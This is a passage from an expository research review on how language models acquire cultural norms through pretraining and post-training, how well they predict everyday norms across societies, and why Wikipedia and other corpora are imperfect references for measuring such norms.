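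Random answers are also widely spread, so the base model's wider spread doesn't by itself show knowledge. The model gave the respondent's actual answer 50.3% of the time, slightly less than the 52.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each question. It also received its instructions as plain text to continue, while the assistants had a chat prompt. Still, of all the models Ziaei tested, the base model came closest to the real distribution of answers within countries, so its wider spread was probably not all noise.

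### What the later training data contain

One possible explanation for the changes at supervised fine-tuning is that the data for that stage contains much less about culture than web text does. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) checked for this difference in *The Culture Funnel* by having a language model tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets for cultural knowledge, social dynamics, preferences, biases, and general references such as foods and holidays. Four of the datasets represent successive kinds of training: CulturaX for pretraining, Dolci for supervised fine-tuning, UltraFeedback for preference training, and OpenThoughts for training on step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of items tagged as cultural.

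| Subject | CulturaX | Dolci | UltraFeedback | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 64.99% | 12.06% | 17.89% | 0.76% |
| Humanities and arts | 88.26% | 49.02% | 35.70% | 26.03% |
| Social sciences | 87.26% | 39.49% | 32.18% | 21.95% |
| Mathematics | 18.32% | 3.39% | 1.34% | 0.62% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but the overall share rises between Dolci and UltraFeedback, partly because 42% of the tagged Dolci items are mathematics, which has little cultural content. The share falls at every step within the humanities and the social sciences, although OpenThoughts has only 73 humanities items.

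Part of the drop after pretraining comes from the method. The tagger processed whole documents from CulturaX, up to 5,000 tokens long, but only the prompts in the later datasets. A long web page is far more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question. The researchers tagged only prompts because they reasoned that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but an answer can also carry norms when the prompt has no cultural marking. A request for a polite email to one's manager, for example, need not mention a country, yet any reply follows somebody's idea of politeness. The pretraining sample also contained 10,000 documents from almost every language, however small, so its 65% is not the share in the text that a typical model is trained on.

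The tags are uncertain. The tagger's agreement with the majority of human annotators on the cultural category was 0.61 in Hindi but 0.27 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators often disagreed with one another too. Most of the marked items concerned facts or general references, so the figures are weak evidence of how much text on social behaviour each stage contains.

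Post-training data can also have a high share of cultural items. Volunteers around the world wrote the Aya Dataset's prompts in their own languages, and the tagger marked 67.99% of its items as cultural.

### Changing the opinions in the later data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn from fine-tuning datasets, which counting the datasets' contents can't show. It trained the same base models on two popular datasets and compared the stances they took on contested topics. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant items were neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers generated by a model, and 67% of its relevant items supported the position in question. On immigration, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an average probability of taking a neutral stance that rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat,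 and an average probability of taking a supportive stance that rose by 0.15 after training on Alpaca. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so the change in stance was a side effect.

Preference training on two standard datasets then did little to change the model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets differed mostly in style and took much the same stance. When they wrote pairs with opposite stances, training on them with DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards one it rarely took.

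Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions in finer steps. They took multiple-choice questions from American surveys that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They used reworded versions of these questions to build eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained three base models in five ways: with supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO (which rewards a model's sampled answers by comparing them with one another), or by both in either order.

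The researchers counted the answers that matched either group's majority and calculated the first group's share of them. A model that copied its training mixture would score 0.7 if 70% of its examples came from that group. On questions that appeared in reworded form in the training set, all five routes made the models more one-sided than the mixture. This exaggeration remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so it didn't come only from always picking the most likely answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training set, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once the mixture passed roughly 70 to 30.

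Whether further training removed a model's political lean depended on the training method. One experiment used eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought all of them back to an even score, but a balanced round of DPO left them close to their starting scores. Two assistants trained on the same final dataset can therefore differ because of earlier training that neither developer has described.

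A model's lean towards a particular group can pass to another model even through text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had the trained models answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models shifted towards the same group as their teacher models. Since many fine-tuning datasets contain responses written by other models, an assistant may get some of its tendencies from another assistant rather than from the web text it was trained on or from human raters.

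### New norms or a choice among old ones

These results could mean that post-training adds norms the model did not have, or that it selects among norms the model had already learned. The second reading is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later learns only which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that vague terms such as "knowledge" have made the hypothesis hard to test, and offers a stricter version. In its experiments, post-training made strong performance on tasks much easier to reach. But the experiments measured only task performance, and post-training could select among abilities a model already has while also teaching it new norms.

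The best evidence that later training selects among norms a model already has comes from Dierking and colleagues. They trained models towards one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. The trained side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability and left the ordinary answers mostly unchanged. This suggests that the one-sided training had made the other norm harder for the models to use without erasing it, although the recognition training may have retaught some of it. At least one of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens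 when a developer first tunes a base model.

The partial effect of DPO in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggests the same conclusion, as does the formula for ideal preference training, which can only multiply the probabilities that the starting model already gives. A response that the starting model almost never produces therefore needs a very large reward to become common. Supervised fine-tuning is not tied to the starting model's probabilities in this way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, whereas tightly constrained reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour the model already has.

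The results for WildChat, Alpaca and the survey mixtures support the first reading, because the models' stances shifted in whichever direction the researchers chose for the later data. But they are stronger evidence that later training changed how often the models expressed a stance than that it taught them new norms. A base model's web text almost certainly included both Democratic and Republican opinions, and Liu and colleagues did not score their base models before training, so nobody knows which answers those models already favoured. CROQ and RoleConflictBench don't separate the readings either. They show that a model's choices changed, but the model could have learned both the old and the new choice in pretraining.

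Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual base model twice on the same examples, adding labels for culture, place, subject and task the second time. With the labels, accuracy on NormAd, a test of what is socially acceptable in 75 countries, rose from 65.4% to 73.4%, but accuracy on a test of everyday cultural facts did not improve. The labels added no new examples of how people behave, so they probably helped the model use what it had already read.

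Any base model that writes fluent Hindi has already learned both the plain verb form *hai* and the honorific *hain*, so post-training doesn't have to teach it either one. But post-training can easily change how often the model uses *hain* for a child or a convicted criminal, and a comparison with Wikipedia measures those frequencies.

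## How well models predict norms when asked

Researchers can test how well a model predicts norms, at any stage of its training, by comparing its answers with survey results. Ratings are easy to score. If people rate a behaviour 6 out of 9 on average and the model estimates 4, it is off by 2 points. Norms written as sentences, like those GPT-4 drew from film plots, need a judge to decide whether two of them mean the same thing.

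### Everyday norms in the United States

Results for a single country look very good. Eriksson and colleagues cite an American study, by a team that overlaps with their own, in which models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants. The participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 555 scenarios, such as writing at a job interview or kissing at the movies, on a scale from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating for each scenario.

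GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings (a correlation of 0.94). Their average error was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. With whole-number estimates, GPT-4.5 still beat 99.6% of participants, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7%, GPT-5 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison with people gives the model an advantage, because the model had to estimate the group's average while each participant gave a personal opinion. If half of a group rates eating on a bus 3 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 5 and everyone is 2 points away from it, including people who know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5.5 is closer than any of them. A fairer comparison would ask people to guess the average too, which the researchers suggest for future work.

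*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes the view that a model is a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", since many people contributed to its training text. If the model in effect pools their opinions, its answers can be closer to the average than nearly any one person's, without the model understanding social life better than they do.

Still, 0.68 points is a small error, and people rarely write these norms down. The researchers conclude that a model can learn them from language alone. That goes a little further than the evidence, because all four models are assistants, and human feedback in post-training may also have taught them something about appropriate behaviour.

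The models also made similar mistakes. People gave mumbling at the movies an average rating of 4.00, while the four models estimated between 1.04 and 1.92. The researchers suggest that the models relied on the word's negative connotations and missed that mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. For kissing at the movies, people's average was 4.57 and the models' estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53, perhaps because such scenes are common in fiction. Across all scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

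### The same test in 90 societies

A model could predict American norms well and other societies' norms poorly. Eriksson and colleagues checked this with their 90-society test, which takes its human ratings from the survey *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each prompt named a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked for an estimate on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each question five times and averaged the answers. After exploring GPT-5's estimates, they publicly registered two predictions, then tested the other three models and found that both predictions held in each.

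Let hⱼₛ be the average survey rating of scenario s in society j, and mⱼₛ the model's estimate of it. Two measures show how well a model distinguishes societies:

compression ratio for s = SDⱼ(mⱼₛ) / SDⱼ(hⱼₛ)

cross-society correlation for s = corrⱼ(mⱼₛ, hⱼₛ)

SDⱼ is the standard deviation across societies, and corrⱼ is the Pearson correlation across societies. The compression ratio compares the size of the differences between societies, and a ratio below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. The cross-society correlation measures how well the model predicts which societies are stricter about the scenario and which are more lenient. Eriksson and colleagues calculated both measures for each of the 150 scenarios and averaged the results. They also calculated a within-society correlation, which is taken across the scenarios for a single society.

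| Model | Compression ratio | Cross-society correlation | Within-society correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

So the models were good at predicting which behaviours a society accepts, but poor at predicting which societies accept a given behaviour more than others. An invented example with three societies and three scenarios shows how both can be true. Each cell gives the survey average and then the model's estimate.

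| Scenario | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.2 / 1.7 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 1.4 / 1.7 |
| Eating on a bus | 0.4 / −0.1 | 0.0 / 0.2 | −0.4 / −0.1 |
| Shouting at a funeral | −1.6 / −2.1 | −2.0 / −1.8 | −2.4 / −2.1 |

Within each society, the model's estimates are all off by the same amount (0.5 too low in A, 0.2 too high in B and 0.3 too high in C), so the within-society correlation is 1. But in every row, the survey values fall steadily from A to C, while the model's estimates are highest for B and equal for A and C. The cross-society correlation is therefore 0, and the compression ratio is 0.43. The model correctly rates laughing at parties as more acceptable than shouting at funerals, but its estimates don't reflect which society is more lenient.

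This can happen because scenarios differ far more than societies do. In the example, the gap between the party and the funeral is 3.8 points, while the gap between A and C is 0.8. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that in the real survey, too, the similarities between societies are much greater than the differences. A model that gave the same sensible estimates for every society could therefore do well within most of them. High accuracy in one country, as in the American study, is no evidence that a model can predict what sets that country apart.

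The within-society correlation also does not show whether estimates are consistently too high or too low, since adding half a point to every estimate leaves it unchanged. All four models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 0.64 (GPT-5.4). This helps explain why the models lost most of their lead over individuals. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than those of 82% of its respondents, compared with 46% to 58% for the other three models. In each model's worst society, the figure was between 2% and 17%. The comparison still favoured the models, because respondents were again giving their own opinions rather than predicting the average.

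### How to read the compression ratio

The models understated the differences between societies but exaggerated the difference between good and bad behaviour. Within a society, their ratings were spread across scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as the survey's, so the low ratios don't come from a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

Survey averages based on few respondents vary by chance, which inflates the ratio's denominator. Correcting for this raised the ratios only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. Noise in the model's answers inflates the numerator. On a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.53 with five answers per question and 0.65 with only the first two. Asking each question only once may therefore understate the compression. The choice of societies and scenarios also affects the ratio. GPT-5's was 0.68 on that subset and 0.49 on the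 full set.

A ratio below 1 can be appropriate. Unsure forecasters do best to keep their estimates close to the overall average, and the ratio that minimizes squared error equals the correlation, so a model with a cross-society correlation of 0.3 should have a ratio of about 0.3. By this standard, the four models' estimates varied too much across societies, given how weakly they tracked the actual differences. The weak correlation is therefore the more basic problem, and stretching the estimates until the ratio reached 1 would make most of them less accurate.

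The correlations remained modest (0.26 to 0.40) after Eriksson and colleagues corrected them for noise in both the survey and the models' answers. It also made little difference whether they asked the models to predict survey ratings or to judge directly how appropriate the behaviour was, or whether they used a scale from 0 to 100.

Models' answers can vary about as much as people's on most subjects but much less on the most contested ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared ten models' answers to 63 survey questions about values with those of people in 11 countries. It measured variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. On the questions from the World Values Survey, the average coefficient was 0.21 for people and 0.16 to 0.20 for models, depending on the prompt. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, it was 0.59 for people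 and 0.10 to 0.29 for models, which mostly gave high ratings whatever the country. On abortion, it was 0.45 for people and 0.07 to 0.18 for models.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) had found that much smaller models, such as GPT-2, also varied less between countries on moral questions than people did. However, the paper derived the models' scores from the probabilities of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable", and there is no natural way to match that scale to the survey's.

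### Where models do better

The correlations varied widely between behaviours. For GPT-5, the cross-society correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

These behaviours were distinctive in being seen as vulgar, and were not simply the ones that people disapproved of most or on which societies differed most. The survey asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The larger the share who chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models distinguished societies. With the amount of variation between societies held constant, the partial correlation was 0.48 to 0.54 across the four models. The other two complaints showed no such pattern.

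Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but hardly anyone compares countries on whether one may read a newspaper in the park. This would be another case of reporting bias, here affecting how much text compares societies. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by counting such passages in the training text, and it rests on only 15 behaviours. Models can also rank societies correctly and still misjudge how acceptable a behaviour is. Every model in the American study overrated the acceptability of kissing at the movies, even though models compare societies best on kissing.

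The models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index. These societies tended to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, and both make estimates easier. When Eriksson and colleagues controlled for these two properties, most or all of the advantage disappeared, so the amount of English text about rich countries is probably not the main explanation.

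A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. For each society, the researchers measured how much of its difference from the world average a model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and from 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. The models were more accurate overall about the West, but they did not reproduce more of what makes Western societies distinctive. Results may differ for broader moral values. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

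Models were also weak at estimating how norms had changed over time. Twenty-six of the societies had taken part in a similar survey about twenty years earlier, so Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate the ratings at both dates. People had become more permissive in 56% of the scenarios that changed, so always guessing "more permissive" would have been right that often. Gemini got the direction right in 65% of cases and the other models in 46% to 52%. Some of the success came from scenarios about listening to music on headphones. Without those, only Gemini's estimates of change still correlated clearly with the measured change, at 0.35. A model may therefore reflect that norms have shifted without identifying which ones. The two surveys also sampled different people, so part of the measured change may not be real.

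### What the survey itself can support

Local collaborators recruited the survey's respondents through email, social media and survey organisations. On average, 70% were students and the mean age was 28, so the respondents are not a representative sample of the societies surveyed. A typical society's rating of a scenario is based on 54 answers, and a few ratings are based on only one.

Some of the mismatch between models and survey could therefore come from the survey. Eriksson and colleagues give two reasons to think this is not the main explanation. First, the same respondents answered questions about values that also appear in representative surveys, and the differences between societies matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. Second, when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of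 people in general, the correlation across societies between its answers and the students' ratings was still only 0.30.

Neither check rules out errors that affect a whole national sample. If one site recruited mostly theology students, or if a translated questionnaire made "appropriate" sound stricter than in English, that society's averages would be off, and adding more respondents would not fix them. The correction for sampling noise wouldn't remove such an error, because it compares two halves of the same sample. Belief in God is also easier to match across surveys than the acceptability of singing on a bus. The finding that models understate differences between societies seems safer than the exact correlations, since the shortfall is large and appeared under every form of the prompt. But errors in national samples could exaggerate the shortfall too, by making societies look more different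 than they are.

### Does it help to ask in the local language?

The survey used local languages but the main test used English, so the test may have underestimated how well the models can predict norms. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies, using a language from each society's survey, such as Turkish for Turkey.

| Model | Compression ratio: English | Local language | Cross-society correlation: English | Local language |
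|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

Both measures improved in every model, but by different amounts. Claude's ratio doubled, which makes compression look nearly eliminated, but its correlation barely rose because most of the added spread did not match the actual variation in norms.

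The language of a prompt can create differences between countries that have nothing to do with culture. If a model gave lower ratings whenever the prompt was in Turkish, Turkey would look strict even if the model had learned nothing about Turkish norms. Eriksson and colleagues separated the two effects by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones in GPT-5.4 and Gemini but not in GPT-5 or Claude, and neither improvement was larger than its standard error. Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia avoided the problem of different languages, because respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the surveyed difference between the two, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

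*LLMs and Cultural Values* separated language from culture in another way. One version of its prompt used a country's language without mentioning the country, another named the country's people in English, and a third did both. Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but naming the culture brought them closer to the survey answers of people there. For individualism, one of the survey's dimensions of culture, the models' average correlation with people across countries was 0.36 with the language alone, 0.78 with the culture named in English, and 0.59 with both. Over all the questions, doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

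Prompting a model in Hindi changes its output, but both studies suggest that this alone does not reveal what Hindi speakers think. Researchers need human responses for comparison to tell whether the change brings the output closer to Hindi speakers' views.

### When the prompt names no society

People seldom tell a chatbot which country's norms they mean, so Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society. They then compared this default profile with the same model's profiles of 90 named societies. For three models, the default profile was closest to the United States profile, with an average distance of 0.11 to 0.20 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to the Australian profile (0.16), followed by the United States profile (0.17).

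The models don't treat the United States as a typical society, which rules out one simple explanation for this result. When the researchers ranked each model's 90 profiles by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

The models' default profiles resemble what the models say about the United States, but they are not closest to the norms Americans reported in the survey. When the 90 societies were ranked by how closely respondents' actual answers matched the default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. An American who asks about etiquette without naming a country therefore gets roughly what the model would say about Americans, including whatever it gets wrong about them.

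Other studies find that models default to American or Western values, but they do not always separate a model's picture of a country from the country itself. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a standard survey of cultural values, and most leaned towards the United States when the prompt named no culture. Telling the models to answer as people of a given country moved seven of the eight closer to that country, though they had trouble with Japan and China. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which compared only 11 countries, the models stayed closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. People in those four countries gave similar answers, so a model whose default is close to one of them will be close to the other three as well.

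### Knowing a convention and using it

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses units of measurement to test for a gap between predicting a norm and using it. In the test conversations, a user hints at where they live, for instance by mentioning a purchase from the French retailer Fnac or giving a phone number in the French format. The user then asks about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. A French user should get an answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. The researchers scored only the unit, so a model could misread the thermometer and still be scored as correct.

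The study used conversations built for ten countries and gave each model two tasks. In one, the model had to name the user's country. In the other, it had to answer the question in a way that suited the user, without being told to work out where the user was from. The main results cover 3,672 conversations.

With no hints, the models almost never named the right country, but they chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time, since a common unit is often correct by luck. One hint raised their accuracy on countries to around 80%, and two made it almost perfect. Their accuracy on units rose much more slowly and stayed much lower. When the user stated their country, the gap between the two narrowed for every model except Meta's Llama. The hints were clear enough, since people who played the chatbot's part chose the expected unit more than 85% of the time.

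The models had the facts they needed. When the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering, the best models did at least as well on units as on countries. Larger models benefited more, and some smaller ones still did worse on units. The test mostly used small or medium-sized open models, along with a fast, cheap version of Gemini, so the gap may be smaller in the strongest current models even without that prompt.

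Without any hints, most models declined to guess the user's country, and those that guessed usually chose the United States. Yet the models overwhelmingly used metric units, which Americans generally don't. Prices were the exception, with Gemini answering in dollars every time. Word frequency on the web explains only part of this. In the large web collections that Miao and colleagues searched, "USD" was about twice as frequent as all the other currencies in the test combined, which fits the dollar answers. But about 70% of mentions of speed used imperial units, and the models still preferred metric ones. A model can default to American norms on one question and not on another, so a single test can't establish its default culture.

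Units are an easier case than norms, because a country's official unit of temperature can be looked up, while people within a country disagree about whom to honour and how. The prompt also told the model to suit its answer to the user, which someone asking for a Hindi biography doesn't do. If models overlook a fixed convention even when told to consider the user, researchers can't assume that they will apply a less settled one without being told.

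The step-by-step instruction that closed the gap shows what a model can do when told to consult its knowledge, but few people who ask for a temperature or a biography would think to add it. Researchers who include it in their prompts will therefore overestimate how often the model follows local conventions in ordinary use.

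## What Wikipedia and other corpora record about a community

Researchers need a reference corpus instead of a survey to test whether a model's writing follows a norm as people's writing does. The choice of corpus matters because each one has its own writers and rules, so a model could match one corpus but differ from another in the same language.

### Choosing a corpus

A corpus suitable for studying a norm meets four conditions. Researchers can tell which community the authors belong to. The texts are all of one kind, so differences between them don't merely reflect genre, as they might between a joke and an obituary. There are many comparable cases, such as thousands of biographies of people who differ in age, sex and fame. Finally, the writers decide for themselves whether to follow the norm. If a publisher's style guide requires the respectful verb for everyone, the corpus shows little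 beyond that rule.

Wikipedia articles may contain few honorifics even in a language with a rich system of them. Mukherjee and colleagues started with the 100 largest language editions of Wikipedia and selected 11 languages that, at least in theory, require writers to mark respect for a third person. They dropped Japanese and Korean after finding mostly neutral forms in 100 articles from each. From the rest, they chose Hindi and Bengali, for which they could find reliable native speakers.

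In a pilot study, newspapers used respectful forms for nearly everyone, probably because reporters write mostly about politicians and celebrities and because editors insist on respectful language. Social media posts vary more, but partly with the writer's mood. For example, cricket fans who normally use respectful forms for their team's players may drop them after a defeat. Wikipedia seemed a middle ground between the two, since its style is formal but it has no clear rule on honorifics.

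Surveys have different strengths. Researchers can choose the respondents and the cases, but they get answers to questions instead of ordinary writing.

| Source | Authors | Kind of text | Comparable cases | Freedom to choose the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Volunteers, mostly under usernames | Encyclopedia articles | Many biographies, nearly all of notable people | No clear rule on honorifics, but other editors can change the wording |
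| Newspapers | Reporters and their editors | News | Many, mostly of high-status people | Editors favour respectful forms |
| Social media | Account holders, often hard to place | Mixed | Many, but hard to match | Free, but moods and loyalties affect it |
| Surveys | Respondents who can state their age, sex and region | Answers to questions | Whichever the researchers ask about | Free, but respondents know that someone is studying them |

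Like the newspapers, Wikipedia is limited by covering mostly people of high standing. In the Hindi sample, 97.0% of the 10,731 subjects counted as famous, which here meant well known and well regarded. Only 83 were infamous and 66 were under 18. If half of the infamous subjects received the respectful form, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. Combinations of traits are rarer still. If fame, sex and age were unrelated, the sample would contain about six infamous women over 60. Even a much larger corpus of encyclopedia articles would not show how people write about their neighbours.

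### Whom a language edition represents

Wikipedia depends on a community of largely volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026), who are very few compared with the number of people who speak the language they write in. Bengali has about 237 million native speakers. In 2026 its Wikipedia had about 191,000 articles and 1,800 active editors a month, or about one editor for every 130,000 native speakers. Hindi Wikipedia has about 172,000 articles and 938,000 registered accounts, but the accounts include everyone who ever signed up, so they are a poor measure of how many people write the articles.

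Most Wikipedia editors are men. In a worldwide survey of editors in 2011, 91% of respondents were men, according to Wikipedia's page *Wikipedians/Demographics*. The page also cites an estimate of 84% for the English edition in 2008, from a study of whether men were more likely to complete such surveys. By 2020, women still made up about 15% of contributors to Wikipedia and its sister projects. The 2011 survey found that 20% of editors lived in the United States, 12% in Germany, 7% in Russia and 3% in India.

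These figures are old, and most combine all the languages, so we can't use them to describe the editors of one edition today. But they suggest a problem for any study of how Wikipedia treats women. If Hindi articles use respectful forms less often for women than for men, Hindi speakers in general may do the same, or the pattern may be specific to the mostly male group that writes the articles. A survey that recorded each respondent's sex could separate these explanations, which counting verbs in the articles can't do.

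A language can also span several countries. Most contributors to Bengali Wikipedia live in Bangladesh, and a sizeable minority live in the Indian state of West Bengal. In May 2022, the site had 12 million page views from Bangladesh and 4 million from India. A "Bengali norm" measured there is therefore mainly a norm among Bangladeshi editors. This could matter for the 351 deities in the Bengali sample, since most people in Bangladesh are Muslim and most in West Bengal are Hindu. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled each subject as native or foreign to the culture of Bengali speakers, without distinguishing between the two countries.

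Politics can further skew whom an edition represents. Chen (2026) points out in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* that mainland China blocks Wikipedia, so the Chinese edition mostly reflects editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese communities overseas. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a comparison between a model's Chinese output and that edition as a finding about mainland China.

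One person may write many Wikipedia articles and make the same language choices in all of them. Much of Bengali Wikipedia's growth since 2018 came from organised editing events and a few prolific contributors. If one of these contributors wrote 500 biographies of cricketers, all with the same verb forms, those biographies would be much weaker evidence of Bengali usage than 500 biographies by 500 people.

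Some Wikipedia articles hardly reflect the community's own writing. Chen audited 889 articles on general concepts in 20 editions and flagged those that looked translated or automated. An article counted if an editor had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if its creator's username ended in "bot", or if such accounts made up more than half of its recent editors. Chen flagged 41.5% of the Swahili articles, 15% of the Hindi, 13% of the Vietnamese, and 7% or less in most European editions. The overall share was 13.3%, but 664 of the 889 articles came from five editions (Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian), so it is not an average for Wikipedia.

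The audit probably missed many translations, since it could not detect those that editors made by hand or before the tool existed. It covered concepts such as karma and democracy, so its rates may not hold for biographies. An edition's article count can also greatly overstate the size of its community when bots create articles. Vietnamese Wikipedia, which allows this, has 1.3 million articles, more than seven times as many as Hindi Wikipedia.

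Translating from English causes a problem for honorifics because English verbs have no honorific forms for the translator to copy. If the translator starts from a machine-translated draft, the software has already chosen between *hai* and *hain*, and the translator may keep that choice. The article's edit history then lists a human editor even though software chose the verb forms.

### Western content in Arabic Wikipedia

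Even articles written entirely by members of a community may be mostly about other places. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) compared six Arabic corpora that developers use to train language models: two collections of local news, one of international news, a large web crawl, Arabic Wikipedia and 60 million tweets. They wanted to know how often something Western appeared in each corpus where an Arab reader would expect something Arab.

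Their test set, CAMeL, preceded the CAMeL-2 set that Naous and Xu later used to study word frequency. CAMeL has 20,368 names, dishes, places and other items, each linked to Arab or Western culture. The corpus comparison used 250 prompts based on real posts on X, each with a gap in place of an Arab item. One translates as "What the world spoils my Arab cooking skills will fix, today I made ___".

For each prompt t, the Cultural Bias Score compares every Western item with every Arab item of the same type:

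CBS = (1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

Here a₁ to a_N are the Arab items, b₁ to b_M are the Western ones, and P is the probability that a model assigns to an item filling the gap. The bracketed term is 1 if the Western item is more probable and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the Western item a higher probability. Since every prompt refers to Arab culture, a well-adapted model should score close to 0%.

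To apply this score to a corpus, the researchers trained a 4-gram model on each one. A 4-gram model predicts a word from the three words before it, using nothing but counts:

P(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃)

In the cooking prompt, the last three Arabic words before the gap mean "Arab", "today" and "I made". Suppose that a corpus contains this sequence 20 times, followed by *kabsa* six times, *mansaf* twice, lasagne four times, pizza once and other words the remaining seven times. Lasagne is more frequent than *mansaf* but less frequent than *kabsa*, and pizza is less frequent than both, so the Western dish is more frequent in one of the four comparisons and the score is 25%. Unlike a modern language model, the 4-gram model can't draw on similar sentences elsewhere in the corpus or on anything earlier in the prompt. It therefore generates poor text, but its score is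 a fairly direct measure of what the corpus contains.

Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score of the six, followed by international news and the web crawl. Local news and tweets had the lowest. Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's score to its large share of articles about Western subjects. For the web crawl, they cite research showing that much web text is machine-translated, so some of the Arabic may originally have been English.

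The method may exaggerate the differences. The researchers did not smooth the counts, so a sequence missing from the corpus gets a probability of zero. If neither the Western nor the Arab item ever follows the three words, the formula as written scores the pair as 0, the same as a preference for the Arab item. A corpus could therefore score low simply because it contains few of the prompts' phrases. The prompts also came from X, so their informal wording is probably closer to the tweets than to encyclopedia articles. Neither problem explains why Wikipedia scored higher than local news, which is also formal prose, so the central finding seems sound even if the exact distances are not.

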